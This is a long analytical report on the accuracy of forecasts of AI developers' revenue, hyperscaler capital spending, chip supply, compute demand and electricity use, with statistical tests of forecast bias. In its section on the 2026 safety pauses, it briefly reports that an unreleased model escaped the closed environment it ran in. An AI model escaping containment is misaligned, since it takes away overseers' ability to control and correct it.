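Before the surge, Amodei had defended spending less than some competitors. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim quotes him warning in December that some companies took on too much risk, and argues that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to compute it needed quickly and bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than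 capacity under its multi-year contracts. The loss also reflected $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme, so it overstates the cost of the forecasting error.

By October, however, Anthropic's growth over the whole year looked much closer to the original plan. The table compares its run rate with steady tenfold growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic hasn't published its planned monthly figures, so the steady path is an assumption.

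| End of month, 2026 | Steady tenfold growth | Reported run rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $16 billion | $30 billion | 1.9 |
| July | $34 billion | $65 billion | 1.9 |
| September | $51 billion | $71 billion | 1.4 |
| October | $61 billion | $81 billion | 1.3 |

If the run rate keeps rising by $10 billion a month, as it did in October, it will end the year at about $101 billion, or 11 times its starting level. The plan would then have been nearly right about the year's growth but badly wrong about its timing. Anthropic still had to find capacity for customers who arrived in March, because it couldn't serve them with chips due in December.

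A forecast revised by extrapolating first-quarter growth would have had a far larger error in the opposite direction. At that pace, 80× a year, Anthropic's run rate would have reached about $350 billion by the end of October, more than four times the actual figure.

Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, equivalent to a drop from about 36× a year to under 5×. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but they explain little of the slowdown, because growth would have been only about 52% without them.

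Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) considers the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. If so, the company would struggle to pay for its compute commitments, which require annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Alternatively, a lack of computing capacity could have limited sales, in which case revenue would understate demand. The quarterly totals are consistent with either explanation. October's growth of 14%, equivalent to almost 5× a year, gives little sign of a further slowdown.

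You and Bye suggest that coding agents caused a temporary burst of growth, much as ChatGPT had earlier. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, and its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023 before growth slowed to 3× the next year. On this view, revenue jumps when models become good enough for a new kind of work, then grows more slowly as customers finish adopting them. A forecaster therefore has to predict when models will reach the next such threshold, and can't do so from past revenue alone.

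### Can supply keep up with use?

Revenue measures what customers pay, but the load on the chips depends on how many tokens (pieces of text) the models process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens processed has been growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size grows 3.4× a year.

The researchers modelled Kimi K2.6, a large open model, running on all of Nvidia's recent Blackwell systems, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They calculated how long the chips would need for arithmetic and for moving data, then used 111 test runs to correct for real inefficiencies.

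| Text read for each 1,000 tokens written | Output capacity at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second |

Estimates of demand vary just as widely. All providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, roughly 560 million of those are output tokens, a small fraction of the capacity for such short requests. But if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, often for requests with much longer inputs.

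When demand grows 10× a year and supply 3.4×, the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9× a year. For short requests, demand would take more than three years to grow from its current level to the point where it exhausts the Blackwell systems' capacity. With the longest requests and the highest estimate of engineers' use, demand is already eight times that capacity. The growth rates point clearly to a shortage, but its date is uncertain by years.

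Epoch AI also warns that the token counts don't show which models produced the tokens. If cheap, small models account for most of the growth, the computing needed has grown much less than the token counts. Higher prices would also push users towards smaller models, which are quickly becoming more capable. Anthropic's limits on use at busy times are more direct evidence of a compute shortage in 2026.

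Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a later Epoch estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. The frontier-model range is only about one to six agents for each of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. Whether this capacity is scarce or abundant therefore depends largely on which models people choose.

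Converting revenue forecasts into compute forecasts is unreliable because the ratio between the two can change quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier, while its revenue was about 13 times as high, so revenue per dollar of compute roughly tripled. A forecaster who predicted the revenue perfectly but kept the old ratio would have forecast about three times the actual compute spending.

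### Users and firms

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had aimed for. That date was a target rather than a forecast, so missing it is weaker evidence of misjudgement than the error in the revenue survey. Tech Brew reports that most of OpenAI's users pay nothing and that user growth has been slowing.

The two errors are about the same size when measured in time. If growth was steady over 2025, the three developers' combined run rate would have passed the survey's $16 billion around the end of July, five months before the forecast's target date. The revenue error looks much larger in dollars because revenue was growing nearly fivefold a year.

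The AI Digest survey included one forecast of public interest in AI, the share of Americans who would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, about three times the actual figure of roughly 0.6%, though the same group underestimated AI revenue by half. Epoch AI suspects that many of the forecasters picked a round number. Concern is also a poor measure of use, since people can use a product every day without seeing it as a national problem.

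AI 2027 predicted that in 2025 personal assistants able to operate a computer would struggle to gain widespread use, while coding agents changed their users' professions. The AI Futures Project, grading its own scenario, judges that this was broadly correct. At least in this case, the forecasters did not assume that impressive technology would spread quickly.

The most useful test of forecasts of business adoption comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in six months. Researchers can compare the share of firms that expect to use AI with the share that report using it six months later. Suppose 10% of firms use AI, 13% expect to in six months, and 12% eventually do. Adoption would have risen by 2 percentage points instead of the expected 3, so firms would have overestimated the increase by half. The bureau has widened its question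 from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, so answers to the new question can't be used to test expectations recorded under the old wording.

The consultancy McKinsey found in its 2026 survey that the share of companies reporting an effect on profit from AI had not risen. This is consistent with the growth in AI developers' revenue, because customers may pay for AI long before they see any benefit. The result is a forecast error only if somebody had predicted a rise. The average gain could also grow while the share stays the same, because the share counts companies regardless of how much they gained.

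Anthropic's customer data help explain how revenue could grow much faster than adoption. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), meaning that existing customers as a group were spending about nine times what they had spent before. Total revenue over the latest twelve months was about 13 times the previous year's. If both figures compare the same periods, roughly 70% of the latest revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier.

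The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from over 950 to over 11,900. Much of that increase could have come from existing customers whose spending passed the threshold, so it doesn't show that the number of firms using Anthropic's products grew twelvefold.

There is strong evidence that forecasters underestimated revenue for 2025, and their forecasts for 2026 also look too low. The evidence that they overestimated how widely AI would be adopted is much weaker, because it rests on a missed target and a question about public concern. Raising revenue and adoption forecasts by the same factor would assume that past forecasts of spending per customer and of the number of customers had the same record of error. Existing customers can't increase their spending ninefold every year, so continued revenue growth will depend more on firms that have barely started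 to use AI.

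## Why forecasters change their numbers

Forecasters usually give a reason when they revise a figure, but that reason may not be the actual cause. A bank that raises its forecast of data-centre spending "because of strong demand" may simply have copied new guidance from the companies it follows. A stated reason is more likely to be the real cause if the information was new, arrived before the revision, and was significant enough to explain the size of the change.

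### Six kinds of reason

Most of the reasons forecasters give fall into six groups, and each should change the numbers in a different way. The last column of the table gives a further check for each group.

| Stated reason | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Demand news | An AI developer's sales slow down | Do rental prices and the use of existing chips fall too? |
| Finance | Lenders charge more or refuse loans | Do builders that depend on borrowing cut more than rich ones? |
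| Technical change | A cheaper way to train a model | Does total use of compute fall, or only the compute per task? |
| Physical limits | A site waits for its grid connection | Do forecasts for much later years stay the same? |
| Policy | A government restricts chip exports | Does the change fall on the restricted products and countries? |
| Corrected data | A company counts its sales differently | Does the figure change although nobody buys more or less? |

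Weak demand and short supply can both lower a spending forecast, and rental prices can help distinguish them because weak demand pushes prices down while short supply pushes them up. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the investor Stephanie Link said data-centre spending up to 2030 might be $3–4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion her firm had projected. Yet CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that prices for its older chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and was renewing contracts at a 20% premium. Demand had clearly not fallen by then, though a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about spending in 2030.

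Corrected data can look like bad news about demand. In October 2026, a $20 billion drop in OpenAI's expected revenue helped push the Nasdaq down 1.4%. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın gelir beklentisinde 20 milyar dolarlık düşüş* explains that the gap arose when investors tried to restate OpenAI's projections using Anthropic's method of counting cloud sales, so it didn't measure how much customers were buying.

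### A 40% cut in eleven days

On 13 November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40% for 2030, to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the firm cut its forecast mainly because revenue growth at the leading AI developers had slowed and builders were finding it harder to borrow money or sell shares. Delays to 5.8 GW of American data-centre capacity were a smaller factor, and regulatory setbacks also reduced the capacity expected in 2028.

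*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) points out that SemiAnalysis had published its previous edition only 11 days earlier. Daniel Newman, head of the research company Futurum, asked whether demand could have collapsed in that time. He objected that SemiAnalysis had just identified more than 9 GW of data-centre capacity behind SpaceX's expansion plans, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*.

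Some of the bad news predated the previous edition. The third quarter had ended in September. Ma (2026) reported in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* that by 31 October OpenAI had cut its fundraising target and the rating agency S&P Global had lowered its outlook on Meta to negative. SemiAnalysis may have needed time to work such news into its model, and outsiders often learn private companies' quarterly revenue late. The US midterm election on 3 November certainly fell between the two editions. Newman links the data-centre delays to the election, but SemiAnalysis ranked those delays below revenue and finance.

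The delays are also too small to explain the cut. OpenAI has committed $1.4 trillion for 30 GW, and at that price the 5.8 GW of delayed capacity would cost about $270 billion, including buildings. The cuts for 2027–2030 total about $1.6 trillion, so even cancelling all the delayed capacity would account for only about a sixth of them. A delay should also matter less in later years, but this cut grows from 19% for 2027 to about 40% for 2029 and 2030.

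Limits on borrowing fit SemiAnalysis's revisions better than a general fall in demand does. SemiAnalysis cut its projection of Nvidia's 2030 computing revenue by 66%, and Nvidia sells more than its competitors do to small cloud companies that depend on borrowing. It left its forecast of Broadcom's chip shipments unchanged because Broadcom can guarantee its customers' loans. It also kept its 2027 and 2028 forecasts for Trainium, the chip made by Amazon, which has ample cash. A general fall in demand would probably have reduced the Broadcom and Trainium forecasts too.

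Lower prices explain much of the rest. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for the total silicon area of AI chips shipped in 2026–2030 by 17%. Forecast spending over the same years fell by about 31%, which implies that buyers will pay about 17% less per unit of silicon. Price and shipment volume therefore contributed about equally, although some of the lower price may reflect a shift away from Nvidia's expensive chips. UDN's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈* reports that SemiAnalysis expects competition to reduce Nvidia's profit margins. Such competition is a separate cause from weak demand, and it would let buyers get more computing power for their money.

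SemiAnalysis still expects spending to rise about 21% in 2028, from $627 billion to $758 billion, although UDN also describes the 28% cut to its forecast for that year as a fall from the year before.

Clubic's *Accueil mitigé de GPT-6.2* cites a later Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate had stayed close to $50 billion from September to November, about 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. This supports SemiAnalysis's concern about revenue. But the November figure can't have caused the revision, because SemiAnalysis published the revision before the month ended.

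### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones. Its developers said that training the underlying model had cost about $6 million, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (Barchart). On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). The bank Jefferies thought the news had dampened some of the excitement about capital spending after large commitments the previous week (Li_Dan, 2025, *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value*).

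The information had already been public for a week by that day, Bicheno (2025) notes in *AI incumbents wrestle with their DeepSeek hangovers*. A share price reflects expected profits over many years, so the 17% fall in Nvidia's was not a forecast that companies would spend 17% less. Investors could have expected the same spending but more competition for Nvidia.

Within days, according to Barchart, Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of 2025 growth in capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft from 28% to 32%, for a total of $317 billion. That total was about $10 billion higher than before. Meta also raised its guidance for the year to $64–72 billion, and in July it lifted the bottom of that range to $66 billion, as Nguyen and Bary report. The four companies eventually spent far more than either of Morgan Stanley's forecasts.

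One popular explanation was the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who argued that more efficient use of coal would increase total coal consumption. If a new method cuts the computing needed for a task by 90%, total computing still rises when people run more than ten times as many tasks. This could happen with AI, but the increased forecasts don't show that it did. Companies had announced large spending plans before the shares fell, and Morgan Stanley revised its estimate around the time Meta and Microsoft reported their results. Those plans could have raised the forecast even if DeepSeek had never released a model. Forecasts might also have risen further without DeepSeek.

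### Export controls on the H20

Policy changes are easier to trace because they have dates and apply to particular products. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell the H20, its only AI processor approved for export to China. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion but wrote off $4.5 billion because it reused about $1 billion of materials. It also lost $2.5 billion of revenue in the quarter to April.

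The controls also reduced Nvidia's guidance for the quarter to July by about $8 billion, or 15%. The rule change was new, came before the guidance and was large enough to explain the reduction.

Outsiders cannot check the $8 billion directly, because it depends on what Chinese customers would have bought without the controls. Those customers had stockpiled H20s before the restrictions, according to TrendForce, so they might have bought fewer in the next quarter anyway. Nvidia also had a reason to estimate high, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long criticised the controls and a larger estimated loss strengthened his case.

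Published sales figures don't provide a simple check either. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia's sales to customers with a billing address in China were $2.8 billion in the July quarter, only $0.9 billion lower than a year earlier. The $8 billion is measured against the sales Nvidia would otherwise have expected, not the previous year's, and customers don't always use chips in the country where they are billed.

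Analysts had probably already allowed for most of the loss from the controls, since their average forecast for the quarter was $45.9 billion, just 2% above Nvidia's guidance. They may also have expected weaker sales elsewhere. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, estimated the future size of the Chinese market for AI chips at nearly $50 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported in May. Her estimate covers the whole market, so adding it to the reduction in Nvidia's guidance would count some of the same sales twice.

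### The safety pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was running in. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to develop advanced models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

The following Monday an index of chipmakers' shares fell almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by 1–2%. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who explained that if AI progress slowed, the largest buyers of chips could stop building data centres and collect the profits from existing ones. But Luria doubted that the developers were slowing down, because none had announced a moratorium on training. Oil prices and interest rates were also rising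 that day, so the pauses were not the only possible reason for the fall.

Other investors expected little lasting effect. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* argued that a slowdown would threaten one source of demand for compute, the race to improve models, but that wider use of existing models would keep demand growing. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) quotes an investment strategist who thought slower development might help companies earn money from what they had already built.

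Nobody appears to have cited the safety pauses as the reason for changing a forecast of AI spending. On 2 November the bank UBS raised its forecasts of AI capital spending to $1 trillion for 2026 and $1.4 trillion for 2027, citing stronger commitments from the largest cloud companies. According to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*, UBS listed several developments that could change its view, including weaker revenue at AI developers, more efficient algorithms and tighter finance, but safety pauses were not among them. EconoTimes doesn't include them among SemiAnalysis's reasons for its cut either.

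The pauses may still have had an indirect effect through finance. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because a listing would be inappropriate while concern about AI safety was growing (StartupCafe, *OpenAI (ChatGPT) renunță la listarea la bursă în 2026*). SemiAnalysis later blamed scarce finance for much of its cut, but it was mainly concerned about projects without a large cloud company behind them. The connection is speculative without evidence that OpenAI's decision made those projects harder to finance.

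### Guidance that companies can beat

Forecasters rarely explain how their employers, clients or sources influence their numbers. The best evidence on this comes from forecasts of company earnings, which analysts have made every quarter for decades.

*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) studied forecasts of American companies' earnings from the mid-1980s to 2001. Analysts usually started too high and lowered their estimates as the earnings announcement approached. By the mid-to-late 1990s, their last estimates had become too low on average, so companies could announce earnings that beat them.

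Managers had a reason to encourage low final forecasts. Many companies let them sell their own shares only in a short period after results were announced, when results above the forecast would raise the price. Analysts' final forecasts were too low 66% of the time at firms whose insiders sold more shares than they bought, compared with 54% at other firms.

Richardson and colleagues could not observe what managers told analysts, so their evidence for guidance is indirect. Later accounting research also disputes the link between downward guidance and managers' sales of their own shares, because it found no extra guidance of this kind before those sales. Analysts may have had their own reasons to cooperate. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts who moved from optimistic to pessimistic forecasts were less likely to lose their jobs, and inferred that they gained better access to management. Companies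 can also have incentives to guide analysts upward and then deliberately miss the forecasts, which Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) examine. For instance, a company about to buy back shares would benefit from a lower price.

This mechanism could explain why Nvidia regularly beats its revenue guidance by a few per cent, but it can't explain why early forecasts of AI spending were so low. Analysts in Richardson and colleagues' study started with high forecasts and lowered them, while analysts forecasting hyperscalers' capital spending started low and raised theirs. Companies also have no obvious reason to want their capital spending to exceed forecasts, since investors often worry that they are spending too much.

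Anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust it too little, is a more likely cause of those low early forecasts. According to Nguyen and Bary, analysts in August 2025 expected 2026 spending to rise by only $7 billion at Microsoft and $9 billion each at Google and Amazon. They expected a rise of $25 billion at Meta, half of the small total increase, after Meta's chief financial officer had said that spending would grow in 2026. Anchoring on company statements would produce this pattern, although analysts may have had other reasons to single out Meta.

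Analysts can reasonably stay close to a company's guidance, because the company knows its own plans best. This becomes a bias only if the company's results keep differing from its guidance in the same direction and analysts fail to allow for it. For example, they have not fully allowed for the caution in Nvidia's guidance.

### Who gains from a high number

Chipmakers benefit when investors and suppliers expect large sales, and AI developers can raise money more easily if investors expect fast growth. Stock analysts can also have an incentive to publish optimistic long-range forecasts, because these please the companies they follow and encourage clients to trade.

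In November 2026 Altman warned that several chipmakers were planning on orders from the same few customers, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*. Suppose the leading AI developers will buy 10 GW of chips, and each of three manufacturers expects to supply half of that. Their forecasts then add up to 15 GW, even though each might look reasonable alone. The warning deserves some weight because it runs against OpenAI's interest as a chip buyer, which would benefit if manufacturers built too many chips and had to cut prices.

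Such incentives should make forecasts too high, but forecasts for 2025 were too low. OpenAI and Anthropic both earned more than they had projected, and capital spending exceeded analysts' estimates. Either the incentives were weak, or demand grew faster than even exaggerated forecasts assumed. OpenAI's shortfall in November 2026 may reflect the expected bias, but it is a single miss against an internal target, which managers may have set high to motivate staff.

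### Herding and slow updating

Forecasters may stay close to the consensus even when their own evidence suggests a different number, because being wrong alone is riskier than being wrong along with everyone else. Economists call this herding. Evidence from earnings forecasts is mixed. On average, analysts give their private information too much weight, which is the opposite of herding, but they give it too little when it is less favourable than the consensus.

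Forecasts may move together because forecasters are reacting to the same news, as they were after the hyperscalers' guidance in February 2026, so moving together doesn't prove herding. Forecasts converging in a month without news would be stronger evidence of it. In November 2026 UBS raised its forecasts and SemiAnalysis cut its own less than two weeks later, so at least these two were not following each other.

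Forecasters can also respond too slowly to public information, as Nordhaus found in forecasts of the economy and energy use. The August 2025 consensus on capital spending looks like an example from AI, since forecasters took little account of recent growth. Even the stock market took a week to react to DeepSeek.

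## Whether revisions run in one direction

The case for raising today's forecasts rests on the claim that forecasters have mostly revised upward. Analysts' estimates of capital spending fit that claim well, but the IEA's forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2026 was too high, and OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute was far too steep. Statistical tests can show whether forecasts were systematically too high or too low across the whole record, but each test detects a different fault, so a series can fail one and pass another.

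### What each test detects

The mean log error is the simplest test. For a forecast F with outcome Y, the error is e = ln(Y ÷ F). The test compares the average error ē with its standard error:

t = ē ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of forecasts. A t above about 2 means that forecasts ran low by more than chance would usually produce. With logarithms, misses by the same factor in opposite directions cancel. An outcome of twice the forecast gives an error of +0.69 and an outcome of half the forecast gives −0.69, whereas the percentage errors would be +100% and −50%.

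Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fitted a straight line to outcomes and forecasts:

Y = α + βF + v

If α is 0 and β is 1, the forecasts are right on average at every level. A slope below 1 means that forecasters exaggerate the differences between high and low years. The line also divides the mean squared error into three parts:

(mean error)² + (1 − β)² × variance of F + (1 − r²) × variance of Y

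The first part is bias, the second comes from the wrong slope, and the third is scatter that no straight-line correction can remove.

Mincer and Zarnowitz tested business forecasts of the US economy for 1953–1963. One group's forecasts of consumer spending averaged $287.6 billion a year, but the actual average was $296.4 billion. Bias made up 76% of the group's mean squared error, even though its forecasts were almost perfectly correlated with outcomes (r² = 0.995). Any two series that rise steadily will be highly correlated, so a high correlation doesn't show that forecasts are unbiased. Most of the forecasts failed the joint test of α and β, mainly because forecasters had underestimated national output and consumption.

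For quantities that grow exponentially, the line should be fitted to logarithms. If every outcome is 1.3 times its forecast, the slope is 1 and the intercept is ln 1.3, or about 0.26, which is also the mean log error.

Nordhaus's test needs no outcomes, so it suits forecasts for years that haven't arrived. It regresses each revision R on the one before:

Rₜ = a + b × Rₜ₋₁ + error

A positive b means that rises tend to follow rises and cuts tend to follow cuts, while the constant, a, measures steady drift in one direction. Goldman Sachs's consensus for hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending rose from $284 billion to $465 billion, $527 billion, $540 billion, $667 billion and about $800 billion, which gives log revisions of 0.49, 0.13, 0.02, 0.21 and 0.18. Regressing each revision on the previous one gives b = −0.06 and a = 0.15. The size of one revision did not help predict the next, but the typical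 revision was upward by about 16%. Checking only b would therefore have missed the upward drift in a forecast that almost tripled. However, four pairs of revisions at uneven intervals are too few for a reliable estimate.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, combined revisions with outcomes. They regressed the error that remains after a revision on the revision itself:

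Y − Fₜ = c + β(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + error

A positive β means forecasters revised in the right direction but not far enough, while a negative β means they revised too far. A positive c means forecasts tend to be too low, whether the last revision was up or down.

The size of β can be interpreted with a simple model. Suppose that in each period a share λ of forecasters don't update, while the others adopt the best available forecast, E. The average is then

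Fₜ = (1 − λ)E + λFₜ₋₁

which can be rearranged as

E − Fₜ = [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁)

The coefficient β is therefore λ ÷ (1 − λ). If half the analysts update when the best forecast of spending rises from $400 billion to $500 billion, the consensus rises to $450 billion. The remaining error and the revision are both $50 billion, so β is 1.

In an earlier version of the paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, for forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010. That implies a λ of about 0.55, meaning forecasters update every six to seven months on average. They acknowledge that forecasters who dislike changing the story they tell clients would also revise only partially, producing the same regression result. But consumers' and financial markets' inflation expectations, which aren't produced for clients, showed a similar pattern. The delay disappeared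 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so forecasters may react fully to one obvious shock and still be slow to recognise a trend.

Forecasts of AI spending may show the same slowness. The 2026 consensus rose by $127 billion during the results season early that year, then by about another $133 billion. A β of about 1 would produce that sequence. However, part of the second rise came from higher memory prices, which companies reported only later, and one pair of revisions is not enough to establish β.

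### When the average and the individual differ

The average of many forecasts can underreact to news even when the individual forecasters overreact. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression to 22 series of American economic and financial forecasts. For the consensus forecast, β was positive in 17 series, which indicates underreaction. With individual forecasters' revisions and errors pooled, it was negative in 14, which indicates overreaction.

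Suppose two analysts would each forecast $100 billion of spending without any news. Each then learns of a different $10 billion project and doesn't know about the other's. Each should raise the forecast to $110 billion, but both overreact by 50%, about the average that Bordalo and colleagues estimate, and forecast $115 billion. Spending turns out to be $120 billion, so the consensus was too low even though both analysts overreacted to what they knew.

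Not everyone accepts that individuals overreact. The economist Fuhrer examined individual answers to some of the same surveys and found that people significantly underreact to new information. Bordalo and colleagues also found that individuals underreact when forecasting short-term interest rates and unemployment.

Most published forecasts of AI capital spending are averages or medians, so only the data providers can test whether an individual analyst's revisions run in one direction. A consensus that keeps rising does not show that any particular analyst is too cautious.

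### Fourteen AI forecasts and their outcomes

The table below is an original calculation from the forecasts and outcomes described in earlier sections. It leaves out targets, which are not forecasts, and Nvidia's guidance, which the company has reasons to set low. Two of the outcomes are provisional. Capital spending for 2026 is the midpoint of October's guidance, and electricity use for 2026 comes from the IEA's own later figures.

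| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest training run, 2024 (superforecasters) | $35 million | $178 million | 5.09 | 1.63 |
| Cost of largest training run, 2024 (Metaculus) | $128 million | $178 million | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| Cost of largest training run, 2025 (Cotra) | $1 billion | About $500 million | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2024 (analysts) | $200 billion | $250 billion | 1.25 | 0.22 |
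| Four companies' capital spending, 2025 (analysts) | $350 billion | $410 billion | 1.17 | 0.16 |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 (analysts) | $402 billion | $730 billion | 1.82 | 0.60 |
| AI chips running at end of 2025 (AI 2027) | 18 million H100e | 12–16 million H100e | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| Data centres' electricity use, 2026 (IEA) | 640 TWh | 555 TWh | 0.87 | −0.14 |
| Three developers' run rate, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 | 0.64 |
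| Three developers' run rate, end of 2025 (Cotra) | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| Leading developer's run rate, end of 2025 (AI 2027) | $18 billion | $20 billion | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 (OpenAI) | $10 billion | $13.07 billion | 1.31 | 0.27 |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 (Anthropic) | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 (Anthropic) | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | 1.06 | 0.06 |

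Eleven of the 14 forecasts were too low. If the forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, 11 or more would be too low about 3% of the time, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

The 14 log errors add up to about 3.5, so their mean is 0.25, and the typical outcome was about 1.3 times the forecast. Their standard deviation is 0.53, which gives a standard error of 0.53 ÷ √14 = 0.14 and a t-statistic of about 1.8. The 95% confidence interval for the typical ratio of outcome to forecast is 0.95 to 1.75. Even on the generous assumption that the errors are independent, their mean is not quite distinguishable from zero.

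The mean is also sensitive to which forecasts are in the table:

- The superforecasters' $35 million accounts for almost half of the total error. Without it, the typical outcome is 1.16 times the forecast.
- The AI Digest survey's forecast of public concern about technology was about three times too high. Including it lowers the ratio from 1.29 to 1.17.
- Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend to 2025 gives a figure 160 times too high. If somebody had published that as a forecast, it would outweigh all the others, and the typical outcome would be 10% below the forecast.

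Anthropic made its 2025 forecast in December of that year, when it already knew most of the result, and missed by 2%. Neither a sign count nor the mean log error is adequate alone, because a sign count gives that miss the same weight as the superforecasters' fivefold miss, while the mean log error gives the fivefold miss about 80 times as much weight.

### The direction for each quantity

The 14 forecasts look much less one-sided when grouped by quantity. Forecasters underestimated capital spending and revenue every time, and training costs two times out of three. The one forecast of running chips and the one forecast of electricity use were both too high. Giving each of the five quantities equal weight lowers the typical ratio to 1.14.

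Forecasts that have not yet resolved can contribute only revisions:

| Quantity | Errors so far | Revisions to later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training run | OpenAI's 2018 trend far too high | Growth estimate almost unchanged since 2024 |
| Cost of the largest training run | Mixed, more often too low | No comparable editions |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | Too low | Up, with guidance for 2026 level by October |
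| AI chip supply and spending | Mixed | SemiAnalysis cut 2028 and 2030 sharply |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | Unclear | Up by 25% in 2026 |
| Data centres' electricity use | World total for 2026 too high | World total for 2030 almost unchanged |
| American utilities' peak demand | Not yet known | Up, possibly by too much |
| AI developers' revenue | Too low | Up for OpenAI in 2030 |
| Users and business adoption | Weak evidence of being too high | No comparable editions |

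Seven of the clearest sources of fixed-target revisions are Goldman Sachs's consensus, the four companies' guidance, CreditSights, TrendForce, OpenAI's compute plans, and the 2030 projections from the IEA and SemiAnalysis. Together they contain 15 upward revisions and two downward ones. Eleven of the upward revisions were to forecasts of 2026 capital spending by largely the same companies, and one of the other four was the IEA's increase of 0.5%.

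Revisions therefore run in one direction for spending and revenue, but not for electricity or for training compute in FLOP. The record on adoption is too limited to tell.

### Fewer independent cases than forecasts

All the AI forecasts in the table that ran low concern the boom that followed ChatGPT. Five of them are about the revenue of the same few companies in 2025, so their errors are probably correlated. For n errors with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent errors is

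n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the 14 errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about three independent errors. The true correlation is unknown, but 0.3 is modest for companies that buy from and sell to one another. At that correlation, the standard error of the mean log error more than doubles, to 0.32, and the t-statistic falls to 0.8.

Bordalo and colleagues' data illustrate this problem. In all nine of their interest-rate series, the consensus forecast was too high on average, by 0.4–0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to a decades-long decline in interest rates, to which forecasters adjusted only partially. Average errors for most of the other variables were indistinguishable from zero. The nine biased series therefore reflect a single long trend, and a reader who lowered later forecasts to correct for it would have made them less accurate once rates began to rise.

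Overlapping editions of a single series cause a similar problem. Every forecast of 2026 spending made before February 2026 missed the surprise in that month's guidance, so scoring each edition separately would count one surprise as several errors.

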